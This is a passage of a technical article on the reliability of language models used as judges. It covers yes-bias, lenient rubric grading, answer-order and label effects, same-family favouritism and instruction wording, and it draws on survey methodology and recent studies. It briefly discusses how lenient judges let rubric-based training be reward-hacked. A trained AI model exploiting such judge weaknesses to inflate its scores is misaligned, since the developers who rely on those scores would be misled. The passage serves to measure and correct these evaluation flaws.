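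Across five personality traits, this response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Even a small bias would produce a high figure for models if their personalities were very similar, but the bias was also large in absolute terms. Over a wider set of questionnaires and tasks, the bias in open-weight models averaged about five times that of the average human profile, and the bias in proprietary models about two and a half times. Meyer and colleagues point out that the models fell on both sides of neutral. The deference explanation does not easily account for this, because training to please people should push models towards yes, and many of these models leaned towards no.

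### Judges that pass bad answers

None of those models was grading another model's work. When models do grade, their typical error is to approve too much. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%.

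A simple model from *Judging the Judges* (2024) helps to interpret such figures. It supposes that the judge properly evaluates an answer with probability $P_c$, and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability $P_+$. Then

$$\text{valid accepted} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \text{invalid rejected} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

The two rates add up to $1 + P_c$. For a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, $P_c$ is 0.21 and $P_+$ is about 0.95. The judge behaves as if it evaluated about one piece of feedback in five and accepted nearly all the rest. This estimate is crude, but it shows that a judge could reach a 96% acceptance rate while checking only a small share of the feedback.

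A judge can be lenient without favouring the word "yes", by failing to notice faults or by setting a low bar. In *UDHRBench* (2026), judges looked for human-rights violations in answers. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers, by up to twenty to one in Fanar's case, but ChatGPT did not. If the question is whether an answer violates a right, a missed violation is a "no", so this leniency would not be acquiescence.

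A bias towards "yes" matters for rubrics, where a judge's yes/no verdicts become the training reward. Questionnaire designers mix favourable and unfavourable statements so that saying yes to everything earns nothing, but rubric designers mostly don't. In the training rubrics used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), "yes" always earned points. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight in the classified sample. *V-Rubrics* (2026) rewrites pitfalls as things the answer avoids, so that a high score is always good. This makes scoring simpler, but a yes-bias then raises the score on every item and can't be detected from the totals.

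Weak judges over-credit rubric items. Measured against the majority verdict of three leading models, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of medical rubric items and wrongly refused 1.0%. GPT-5's errors were much more balanced, at 4.4% and 3.0%. Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole in 36.0%, treated something unstated as stated in 34.6%, and accepted a loose match in 29.4%. These errors look more like careless reading than a bias toward answering "yes".

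Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's "yes" depends on the answer's content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, deleting whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so deleting the required content lowered them by just 11 and 25 points more. Vague criteria explain some of this. For example, a judge might give credit for "considers the patient's location" because the answer mentions regional guidelines, when the rubric's author wanted it to ask where the patient lives.

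Leniency towards bad answers affects the comparison between two answers, whereas a yes-bias that added the same amount to every answer's score would cancel out. Suppose answer A meets a criterion and answer B does not, and the judge credits 96% of the answers that meet it and 75% of those that don't. If its errors are independent, it credits only A in 24% of cases and only B in 3%. In the other 73% it gives both the same verdict, so the criterion contributes nothing to the label.

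### Asking the question both ways

Balanced keying means asking about the same quality in statements where "yes" is favourable and in others where it is unfavourable. Cronbach proposed it for questionnaires in 1946. Suppose a judge says "yes" to "Is it accurate?" for 80% of answers and "yes" to "Does it contain an error?" for 40%. An unbiased judge's figures would add up to 100%, and these add up to 120%. Let *t* be the true share of accurate answers, and assume that the judge's yes-bias *b* adds the same amount to both rates:

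$$t + b = 80\%, \qquad (100\% - t) + b = 40\%$$

Adding the equations gives *b* = 10 points, so *t* is 70%. Meyer and colleagues use the same arithmetic for personality scales. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as simulated survey respondents, computes the bias as the average of the two yes rates minus 50%, which is also 10 points here. The paper needed to add this index because an earlier audit had subtracted one rate from the other. That difference is zero for a respondent who says "yes" to everything, so it cannot measure acquiescence.

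The correction estimates the overall rate of accurate answers but doesn't label individual ones. At least 20% of the answers must have received "yes" to both questions. If none received "no" to both, then 60% were judged accurate under both questions, 20% were judged flawed under both, and 20% received contradictory verdicts. The estimate of 70% amounts to assuming that half of the contradictory group is accurate, without identifying which half. A developer who needs individual labels could send that group to human readers or leave it out.

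The additive assumption fails badly when the judge mishandles the reversed question. A judge with no yes-bias might rightly call 80% of answers accurate, but overlook the reversal in a third of cases and answer as if the question were still "Is it accurate?". It would then say "yes" to the reversed question 40% of the time (two thirds of 20% plus one third of 80%). These figures are the same as before, but now the true accuracy is 80% and the bias is zero. Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B on the legal texts, where the yes rates for "agree" and "disagree" were only eight points apart.

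The wording of a negation greatly affects how models answer. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right with the prefixes and 17.5% with "not". Guessing would have scored about half, so the model was probably taking "Is it not correct that…?" to mean "It's correct, isn't it?", as many people would. A reversed item should therefore use a plain opposite, such as "inaccurate". Negation doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, though, because Meyer and colleagues' correlations hardly changed when they kept only reversed statements without a negation.

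Answers to reversed questions also need recoding before they are compared with answers to the originals. An early version of the benchmark in *JudgeSense* (2026), by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, included a reversed question about factual errors and counted "yes" to one form and "no" to the other as a disagreement. Judges that answered both correctly therefore looked inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed the question because they reasoned that handling a reversal tests comprehension rather than stability under rewording. Measuring a yes-bias requires reversed questions, but a developer should first check that the judge understands them, using answers of known quality.

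A judge that understands both questions perfectly can still miss errors in the answers. Balanced keying cannot detect this without evidence from outside the judge, because a judge that overlooks a mistake says "yes, accurate" and "no, no error", just as it would for a good answer. Suppose half of the answers are accurate. The judge calls all of these accurate, along with 60% of the flawed ones, so it rates 80% of all answers as accurate. It reports an error in 70% of the flawed answers and 10% of the good ones, or 40% of all answers. The correction still gives an accuracy of 70%, which is 20 points too high.

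The direction of the bias can also depend on how many of the answers are correct. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. If half of the answers are correct, it passes 60%, which is ten points too many. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%, which is six points too few. So a correction that a developer works out on one model's answers may adjust the pass rate in the wrong direction for a better model.

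Finally, the two questions must be opposites. An answer with nine correct dates and one wrong one is arguably accurate but contains an error. A judge may therefore reasonably answer "yes" to both questions, and part of the 10-point "bias" in the example could come from such cases. A better pair would be "Is every factual claim correct?" and "Is any factual claim incorrect?"

### Asking for a choice instead

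Survey designers' other remedy is to replace agreement questions with a direct choice, such as "Is this clause valid or void?". Braun's neutral form does this. Answers shift substantially between it and the yes/no form, which shows that the format matters but not that the direct choice is more accurate. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly accepted only 2% of items in the neutral form, so the extra rejections it gave in the yes/no form lowered its accuracy. Mistral wrongly accepted 48% in the neutral form on another task, where more rejections raised accuracy.

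*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measures bias towards "no" by asking each question in both yes/no and multiple-choice form. If a model answers "no" more often in the yes/no form, the format may be the cause. But models also favour particular option letters, so the multiple-choice form is not a neutral baseline.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with other answer words may not remove the bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) starts from the finding that models asked whether they approve of an action, and separately whether they oppose it, too often say "yes" to both or "no" to both. Its experiments vary the direction of the question, the answer labels and their order to distinguish a preference for a word or position from a preference for the affirmative verdict. A judge that prefers the affirmative verdict will lean towards it however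 the developer labels the options, for example towards "valid" when that word replaces "yes".

When a developer only needs to know which of two answers is better, it works best to show the judge both and ask it to choose. The judge then has no statement to agree with, and any leniency that applies equally to both answers cancels out. This suits preference labels well, but not rubrics that need a separate verdict on each answer. The order in which the answers appear can also bias the choice.

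## Does the order of the two answers decide which one wins?

People who read a list of options tend to favour the ones near the top (a primacy effect), while people who hear the list read aloud tend to favour the ones near the end (a recency effect). Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin offered an explanation in 1987. A reader can consider the first option before going on to the others, and may settle for it to finish quickly. A listener has little time to think about the early options while the interviewer is still reading, and remembers the last one best.

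A language model judge has the whole comparison in its prompt, so it does not have the listener's problem. Order can still matter because most language models process text from start to end, so the judge processes only the second answer with the other in view. This asymmetry does not predict which answer will gain, and some judges favour the first slot while others favour the second. Order decides about one to three percent of verdicts on standard tests for the steadiest judges of 2026, but it can decide more than half when the judge is weaker or the answers are closely matched.

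### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench, gave language models acting as judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 picked the same winner both times in 65% of pairs. Claude v1 did so in 24%, because it usually picked whichever answer came first. In the same year, Lee and colleagues swapped the answers in their experiments with Google's PaLM 2. The largest version picked the same position both times, and therefore a different answer, in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. The largest mostly favoured the first position, while the smallest mostly favoured the second.

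This test is now standard, though those judges are obsolete. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran it on much newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They used 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The last column shows the number of JudgeBench pairs for which the judge chose the same position, first or second, in both orders.

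| Judge | Winner changed, RewardBench | Winner changed, JudgeBench | First slot twice / second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1 / 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 6 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 14 / 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 8 / 37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 24.6% | 9 / 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 83 / 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 34.7% | 27 / 94 |

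Most judges changed their winner more often on the harder pairs when the order was swapped. The slot a judge favoured could also differ between benchmarks. Qwen3 32B leaned towards the first slot on RewardBench (80 pairs to 44) and towards the second on JudgeBench.

The prompt and settings may also affect how often the order decides the winner. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 350 JudgeBench pairs, but its winner changed in only 2.0% of them when the answers were swapped. They limited the model's hidden reasoning but recorded a written explanation with each verdict, while Li and colleagues allowed a little hidden reasoning and no explanation. This difference may account for the gap between 2.0% and 12.9%, though neither team tested this.

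Across 17 judges, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The share of changed verdicts is a safer guide to order effects than their other measure, which is how far a judge's share of first-slot choices lies from 50%. A judge that calls many ties will choose the first slot less than half the time even if it has no order effect. This may explain the result for Qwen 3 8B, which was the furthest from 50%, at 19.2 points, but changed only 18.9% of its verdicts. If it had seen every pair in both orders and never called a tie, the distance could not have exceeded half the share of changed verdicts, or 9.45 points.

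Order effects also remain large on questions of taste. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), eleven judges compared research proposals. Ten of them picked the same winner in both orders 70.6% to 92.5% of the time, while the eleventh, GPT-4o, did so 45.0% of the time. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared ways of placing advertising in an answer. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order was swapped, and even the best judge had a rate of 24.4%.

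Soumik's 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 paper on guessing judges with the same short title) reports a much more reassuring figure. Soumik gave five judges the same answer in both slots, and for each judge, the shares of verdicts for the first and second slots differed by at most four percentage points. But the judges could call a tie, which is an easy decision when the texts are identical. The test therefore shows little about pairs that differ slightly, where a judge may find it hard to choose.

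### Why the favoured slot can change

The layout of the prompt can determine which position a judge favours. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, all cut to a similar relative length, and had to pick a winner. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first in both orders for 7% of pairs and the second for 26%.

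In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article more often, although one of the seven was nearly balanced. A fixed preference for the first or last answer cannot explain this pattern. A developer who moves the source document within a template may therefore reverse the order effect without noticing.

A plausible explanation for order effects is that the judge chooses by position when it cannot detect a difference in quality. The summaries experiment supports this only weakly. Pairs with changed verdicts had an average similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner, and the explanation predicts a much larger gap. However, all the pairs were very similar, which left little room for a difference.

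Li and colleagues' results suggest that the tie-breaker explanation fits some judges but not others. They asked each judge for the probability that its verdict was right. GPT-6 changed its winner in 23 pairs, and had given its original verdict a probability below 90% in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its winner in 77 pairs with usable replies, and had reported at least 90% in 40 of them. Either position did more than break ties for Gemini, or its reported confidence meant very little.

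### Four model families judging one another

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied order effects and judges' bias toward answers from their own model family. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied answers to 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from another model in its family.

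Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Independent noise cannot make a judge's verdicts differ between the two orders at a rate above 50%. If the judge picks one of the answers with probability *p* whatever the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same noise rate as in an audit. This is at most a half, reached when *p* = 1/2. The limit still holds if *p* varies from pair to pair, since the average of numbers no greater than a half is also no greater than a half.

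Now suppose the judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability *s*. After a swap, choosing the same slot means choosing the other answer, so

$$P(\text{winner changes}) = s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

If a judge picks the first slot 80% of the time regardless of the answers, swapping their order changes its winner in 68% of pairs, because it picks the first slot both times in 64% of pairs and the second slot both times in 4%. By the same calculation, Gemma's rate corresponds to picking the first slot about 88% of the time.

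The direction of Llama's and Qwen's choices suggests that they had an order effect, which a rate below 50% does not rule out. The first slot won 77.8% of all the judgments. Ignoring the few ties, this figure equals 50% plus half the difference between the share of pairs in which the first slot won twice and the share in which the second slot won twice, so that difference must be about 56 points. Since only 55.4% of pairs changed winner at all, nearly every change favoured the first slot, including those by Llama and Qwen.

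To measure how much judges favour answers from their own model family, Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as half a win for each answer if swapping the order changed the winner. They then compared each family's win rate under its own judge with its win rate under the other three judges. Gemma's answers, for example, won 54.3% of the time under the Gemma judge and 45.9% under the others, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama.

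Comparing different judges on the same family's answers avoids confusing favouritism with quality. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers would make the Qwen judge look heavily biased, at 16 points, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest. It would also make the Yi judge look unbiased, because Yi's answers were the weakest.

Familiarity may explain part of the favouritism. Judges assigned text from their own model family about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They don't call familiarity the cause, because some other feature of the text could make it both easier to predict and more likely to be chosen.

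Favouring answers from a model in the same family is an attribute bias, and showing each pair in both orders does not remove it. The order effect can also hide it. The average same-family lift was 6.7 points when a pair whose winner changed with the order counted as half a win for each answer. More than half of the pairs changed winner and so contributed nothing to that lift. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points. If all the judges had been equally consistent, leaving out the pairs that changed winner would have raised the lift to only about 15 points (6.7 divided by 0.446, the share of pairs with a consistent winner). The rest of the increase probably comes from differences between the remaining pairs and judges, since Qwen supplied many more consistent pairs than Gemma, so 21.1 points is not a corrected estimate of the bias.

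These are also 2024 models, so the 55.4% is weak evidence of how often a frontier judge changes its winner today. The favouritism deserves more concern, because greater consistency when the answers are swapped is no reason to expect it to disappear.

### Position or the letter B?

A judge that keeps choosing the second answer may be responding to its label rather than its position. Most templates always label the first answer A and the second B, so a preference for the label B and a preference for the second position would produce the same verdicts.

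Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, used a simpler task to separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. They asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 whether excerpts from film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model got all of the positive excerpts right but only 15% of the negative ones. When they swapped the words, it leaned towards "(B) Negative". It could have been favouring either the letter B or the last option, so they moved option B to the top of the list. The model still favoured B, which showed that it was following the letter. When they used the labels P and N instead, it got 75% of the positive excerpts and 96% of the negative ones right.

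Label effects persisted in later models. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that eight models, mostly from 2025, chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by four to seven points, which suggests that the letter caused roughly half of the 11-point excess and position much of the rest. When the options were labeled (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position bias raised their choice of the second option by more than five points. An instruction like the one in the MT-Bench prompt can therefore make the bias worse.

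A developer can measure the effects of order and label separately by showing each pair in four ways, combining both orders of the answers with both assignments of the labels. To cancel the two effects, it is enough to show each pair in both orders, as long as the first answer is always labeled A, because swapping the answers then swaps their labels too. If each label stays with its answer, such as a fixed code for each model, swapping the order doesn't cancel the label effect.

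### What swapping can recover

Survey designers deal with order effects by counterbalancing, which for a judge means showing each pair in both orders or randomising the order across pairs. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds 1.0 to an answer's log-odds. A's log-odds are then 1.5 when it comes first, so the judge picks it 81.8% of the time, and −0.5 when it comes second, so the judge picks it 37.8% of the time. The average over both orders is 59.8%, compared with 62.2% if there were no order effect.

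The average favours the right answer but understates the gap. A probability of 59.8% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.40 instead of 0.5. The gap shrinks further as the order effect grows. If the first slot added 2.0 to the log-odds, the gap would appear to be only 0.21. Averaging the log-odds avoids this shrinkage, but the developer must have the judge's probabilities and trust them.

Developers have several other ways to handle the two verdicts. The table shows the results of applying them to many pairs like this one, assuming the judge samples its verdicts independently.

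| Method | Calls per pair | Pairs with a winner | A's share of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 2 | 100% | 59.8% |
| Discard pairs with two different winners | 2 | 42% | 73.1% |
| Call those pairs ties | 2 | 42% | 59.8%, counting a tie as half |
| Ask once, in random order | 1 | 100% | 59.8% |
| Ask once, with A always first | 1 | 100% | 81.8% |

Discarding inconsistent pairs loses 58% of the data here and exaggerates the gap between A and B. The log-odds that both verdicts favour A, rather than both favouring B, are the sum of the two verdicts' log-odds, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which is twice the true gap. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining labels would therefore overstate A's advantage. Discarding also removes close pairs more often than easy ones, so a reward model would train on fewer of the cases that require fine distinctions.

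Labeling the inconsistent pairs as ties keeps them in the data and gives the same expected result as averaging, but it can discard correct verdicts. Soumik found that, compared with a single call, this rule raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the judge. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where the pairs are deliberately misleading but have a clear winner, the rule lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Every tie on LLMBar counts as an error, which is a harsher penalty than treating it as half a win for each side in training. Even so, a developer who expects most pairs to have a clear winner has little reason to use this rule.

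Letting the judge call ties itself does not reliably help either. In the summaries experiment, adding the option "Equal" made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%. The option worked better when the judge assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis before choosing. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria with neither. But only 9% to 29% of comparisons then had a consistent winner, mainly because the judges called so many ties.

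Asking once in random order takes half as many calls as the other corrections, so the developer can label twice as many pairs with the same number of calls. Each label still contains the order effect, but across many pairs the effect helps A as often as it hurts A, so it acts as noise. This method is attractive when new answers are easy to generate. Asking twice makes more sense when there are few pairs or when each label matters.

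If the developer turns sampling off and keeps only the winner, the judge in the example would always pick the first answer, because whichever answer comes first has a probability above 50%. Discarding would remove every such pair, and random order would give A half the wins on average, so only the probabilities would still show that A is better.

Graded verdicts can preserve some of the same information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2, when the first answer is much better, to −2, when the second is. Suppose a judge gives +2 when answer X comes first and +1 when answer Y comes first. Half the difference between the scores, 0.5, is the preference for X, and half their sum, 1.5, is the advantage of the first slot. With plain A or B verdicts, this pair would look like a tie. The calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, and it becomes less accurate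 near the ends of the scale.

Averaging over both orders barely changes the accuracy of the best judges, because they change few verdicts when the answers are swapped. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-6's accuracy from 92.6% to 92.9%. Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs, the only gain among 18 judges that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that averaging over orders averages a model's preferences without correcting them.

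A developer can save money by swapping the answers and asking again only when the first verdict looks doubtful. This would work well for JEV, the judge that Li and colleagues studied most closely, which returns probabilities without any text. Swapping changed its winner in 95 of 1,850 pairs, and in 92 of those its first verdict had a probability below 90%. Swapping only the 557 pairs below that threshold would have caught those 92 changes with an average of 1.3 calls per pair instead of two. The same rule would have missed over half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes. For open-weight judges, Shaik and colleagues propose predicting a change from the model's internal activations just before its first verdict, which also avoids having to call the judge twice for every pair.

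### When one model always comes first

A fixed order is harmful when each slot always holds the same model's answers. Suppose a developer always puts model X's answer first and model Y's second. X then gets the first slot's advantage in every pair, on top of any real difference in quality. If the two models are equally good and the first slot adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning, X wins 73% of the time. If Y is better by 0.5, X still wins 62% of the time.

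Preference labels usually don't record which answer came first. A reward model trained on them will therefore reward whatever distinguishes X's answers from Y's, such as tone or length, and a policy trained with that reward model would learn to write more like X. The order bias thus becomes a bias toward X's attributes in the training data, even if the judge does not favor X's style.

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. By changing the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions.

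A fixed order can also spoil a test of the judge itself. Norman and colleagues found that the standard way of loading RewardBench for this kind of test puts every preferred answer in slot A. A judge that always replied "A" would get a perfect score, so they randomised the order.

Randomising the order of the two answers takes no extra work, and the developer should save the order with each label. If the order is random, the first answer should win about half the time. A clear departure from half shows an overall order effect, even when the judge has seen each pair only once. This check cannot detect effects that favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

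## Does the wording of the instruction change the verdict?

A developer who randomises the order of the answers still puts the same instruction above every pair, so any effect of its wording reaches all the labels. When researchers reword a comparison instruction without meaning to change the question, recent judges change four to five verdicts in 100 beyond what noise explains. Rewordings that add or remove a criterion can change many more. Some of those changes are what the developer wanted, because the judge is answering a different question.

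### Allow and forbid

Donald Rugg published the best-known wording experiment in 1941. Half of the respondents were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. The two questions are logically equivalent, but Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, while only 54% of the second would forbid them.

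Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap to indifferent people, who say no to both questions, and support this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. On that account, 54% of Rugg's respondents wanted to forbid the speeches, 25% wanted to allow them, and 21% wanted neither. A "no" from the last group counts as opposition to the speeches on the "allow" question and as support for them on the "forbid" question.

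Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the gap again in the 1970s. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports that it was still 18.6 points in 1983. People who were very certain of their view shifted almost as much as the rest (17.0 points against 18.9). Overall, 27 experiments on wording, order and question form gave little support for many survey researchers' assumption that firm opinions protect people from such effects. The exception was when the change was to offer a middle option.

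The size of the gap is hard to predict. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites a meta-analysis that found a large average effect, but with so much variation that some studies would be expected to show the reverse. A 1989 US survey found almost no gap, with 34% of respondents saying they would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% saying they would not allow it. The effect also varies among language models, and Tjuatja and colleagues found some whose answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

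These experiments also cannot show whether "allow" or "forbid" measures opinion more accurately. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that comparing two forms of an opinion question tests consistency but usually doesn't identify the better form. The same is true of comparing a judge's verdicts under two instructions, unless the developer has other evidence about which verdict is better.

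### Eight instructions for the same 500 prompts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) took 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark and fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders, choosing from five verdicts that ranged from the first answer being significantly better to the second being significantly better. Yorke averaged the two verdicts for each prompt and recorded a win for one of the models or a tie.

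The eight instructions differed in three ways. They used either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or a set that put accuracy first. The judge had to either write an explanation before its verdict or give only the verdict label. Some instructions also included a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran each instruction at least twice in October 2026, with sampling switched off. The table compares some of the instructions with the default, which has the usual criteria, an explanation and no task description. The score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are tied.

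| Instruction | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default's | Outcomes that differ between its own reruns | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, run again | about 1 point | 21.2% | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

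The excess is the share of outcomes that differ from those under the default instruction, minus the average rerun rate of the two instructions. For the label-only instruction, this is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points.

Rerunning the default unchanged altered 21.2% of outcomes. Shaik and colleagues' small open-weight judges gave the same verdicts every time with sampling off, but GPT-4.1 runs on a company's servers, and Yagubyan suggests that how such servers batch requests and round off numbers can change a verdict. The rate is also high because Yorke chose two closely matched models and because each outcome depends on two calls. Only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other, and the remaining changes were into or out of a tie.

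Ties also account for most of the label-only effect. They rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes, while only 4.0% of outcomes switched winner. A developer who discards ties would therefore lose more than twice as many pairs with this instruction. But outcomes were much more repeatable with it, perhaps because a judge that writes no explanation produces less text in which runs can diverge. Yorke had no human verdicts for these pairs to check whether the extra ties were correct.

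Close cases were the least stable. Rerunning the default instruction changed 43.4% of the outcomes that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins. New instructions also changed fewer outcomes where the margin was wide. This looks like the pattern that Krosnick and Schuman failed to find in people, although they asked people how certain they were, while Yorke inferred certainty from the judge's verdicts.

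### Why a stable total can hide unstable labels

Between the first two runs of the default, 105 outcomes changed. Of these, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes almost cancelled out in the total. A developer comparing two models needs only the total, but it can still be too unsteady for ranking many models on a leaderboard. Three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

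A reward model is trained on individual labels rather than total wins, and opposite sets of labels can produce the same totals. Suppose model X wrote the longer answer to 50 prompts and model Y wrote the longer answer to 50 others. Under one instruction the judge always picks the longer answer, and under another it always picks the shorter one. X wins 50 of the 100 comparisons both times, so the ranking doesn't change, but every label is reversed. A reward model would learn to favour long answers from the first set of labels and short answers from the second.

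Changed labels do less damage to training when the changes are random than when the labels have something in common. If 10% of labels flip at random, an answer that should win 80% of the time wins 74% of the time. The reward model then learns too small a gap between the answers but still ranks them in the right order. Yorke looked for a connection between the changed labels and length and formatting in an earlier set of runs. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though this doesn't rule one out. The study did not train any models, and Yorke presents the consequences for training as hypotheses.

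Survey analysts face a similar problem. According to Kalton and Schuman, experienced analysts distrust the overall percentages for opinion questions and prefer to compare groups of respondents. These analysts assume that a change in wording shifts every group's answers equally, which leaves the differences between groups unchanged. This assumption, known as "form resistant correlation", is often reasonable, but it failed for a question on whether individuals or social conditions are more to blame for crime, where the form of the question changed how the answers related to education.

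Training on preference labels relies on the same assumption, because a reward model learns which features of an answer are associated with winning. A developer comparing two instructions should therefore check how often the longer or more heavily formatted answer wins under each, as well as how often each model wins.

### Rewording a question or asking a different one

In one of Krosnick and Schuman's experiments, some respondents said whether they would favour a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Others chose between favouring the law and thinking that it would interfere too much with citizens' right to own guns. Kalton and Schuman note that adding a consideration, as the second version does, may change the choice that respondents face, in which case different answers are not a sign of bias.

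Yorke's accuracy-first criteria should change the verdict for some pairs, because they tell the judge to prefer a correct answer to one that is more helpful but less correct. The label-only version of the usual criteria removes the explanation, but it also drops the instructions to write a reference answer and to correct mistakes, so its effect can't be attributed to the missing explanation alone. The coding description was false for the 247 mathematics prompts, where the excess was 5.5 points. It was true for the coding prompts, where the excess was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

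If a careful person who understood both instructions could reasonably give different verdicts, the developer has to decide which question to ask. Otherwise, the difference between the model's verdicts is a presentation bias.

JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of rewording. Each of its 880 items, drawn from four tasks, has two instructions meant to have the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The researchers gave both instructions to 25 judges and also repeated identical prompts to measure each judge's agreement with itself. They subtracted this self-agreement from the agreement between the two wordings.

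On the task closest to preference labelling, which has 130 pairs of answers with a clear human favourite, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 4.5 points on average. The drop was 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B and 13.1 for Llama 4 Scout. On the other tasks, the average drop was 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, 5.7 for judging facts, and 18.1 for rating the coherence of a summary. The drop for coherence was so large mostly because that task used a five-point scale.

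Models from the same company tend to behave similarly, and one company supplied seven of the 25 judges. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show that the loss on preferences was above zero, but not that it exceeded two points, the smallest loss they considered meaningful.

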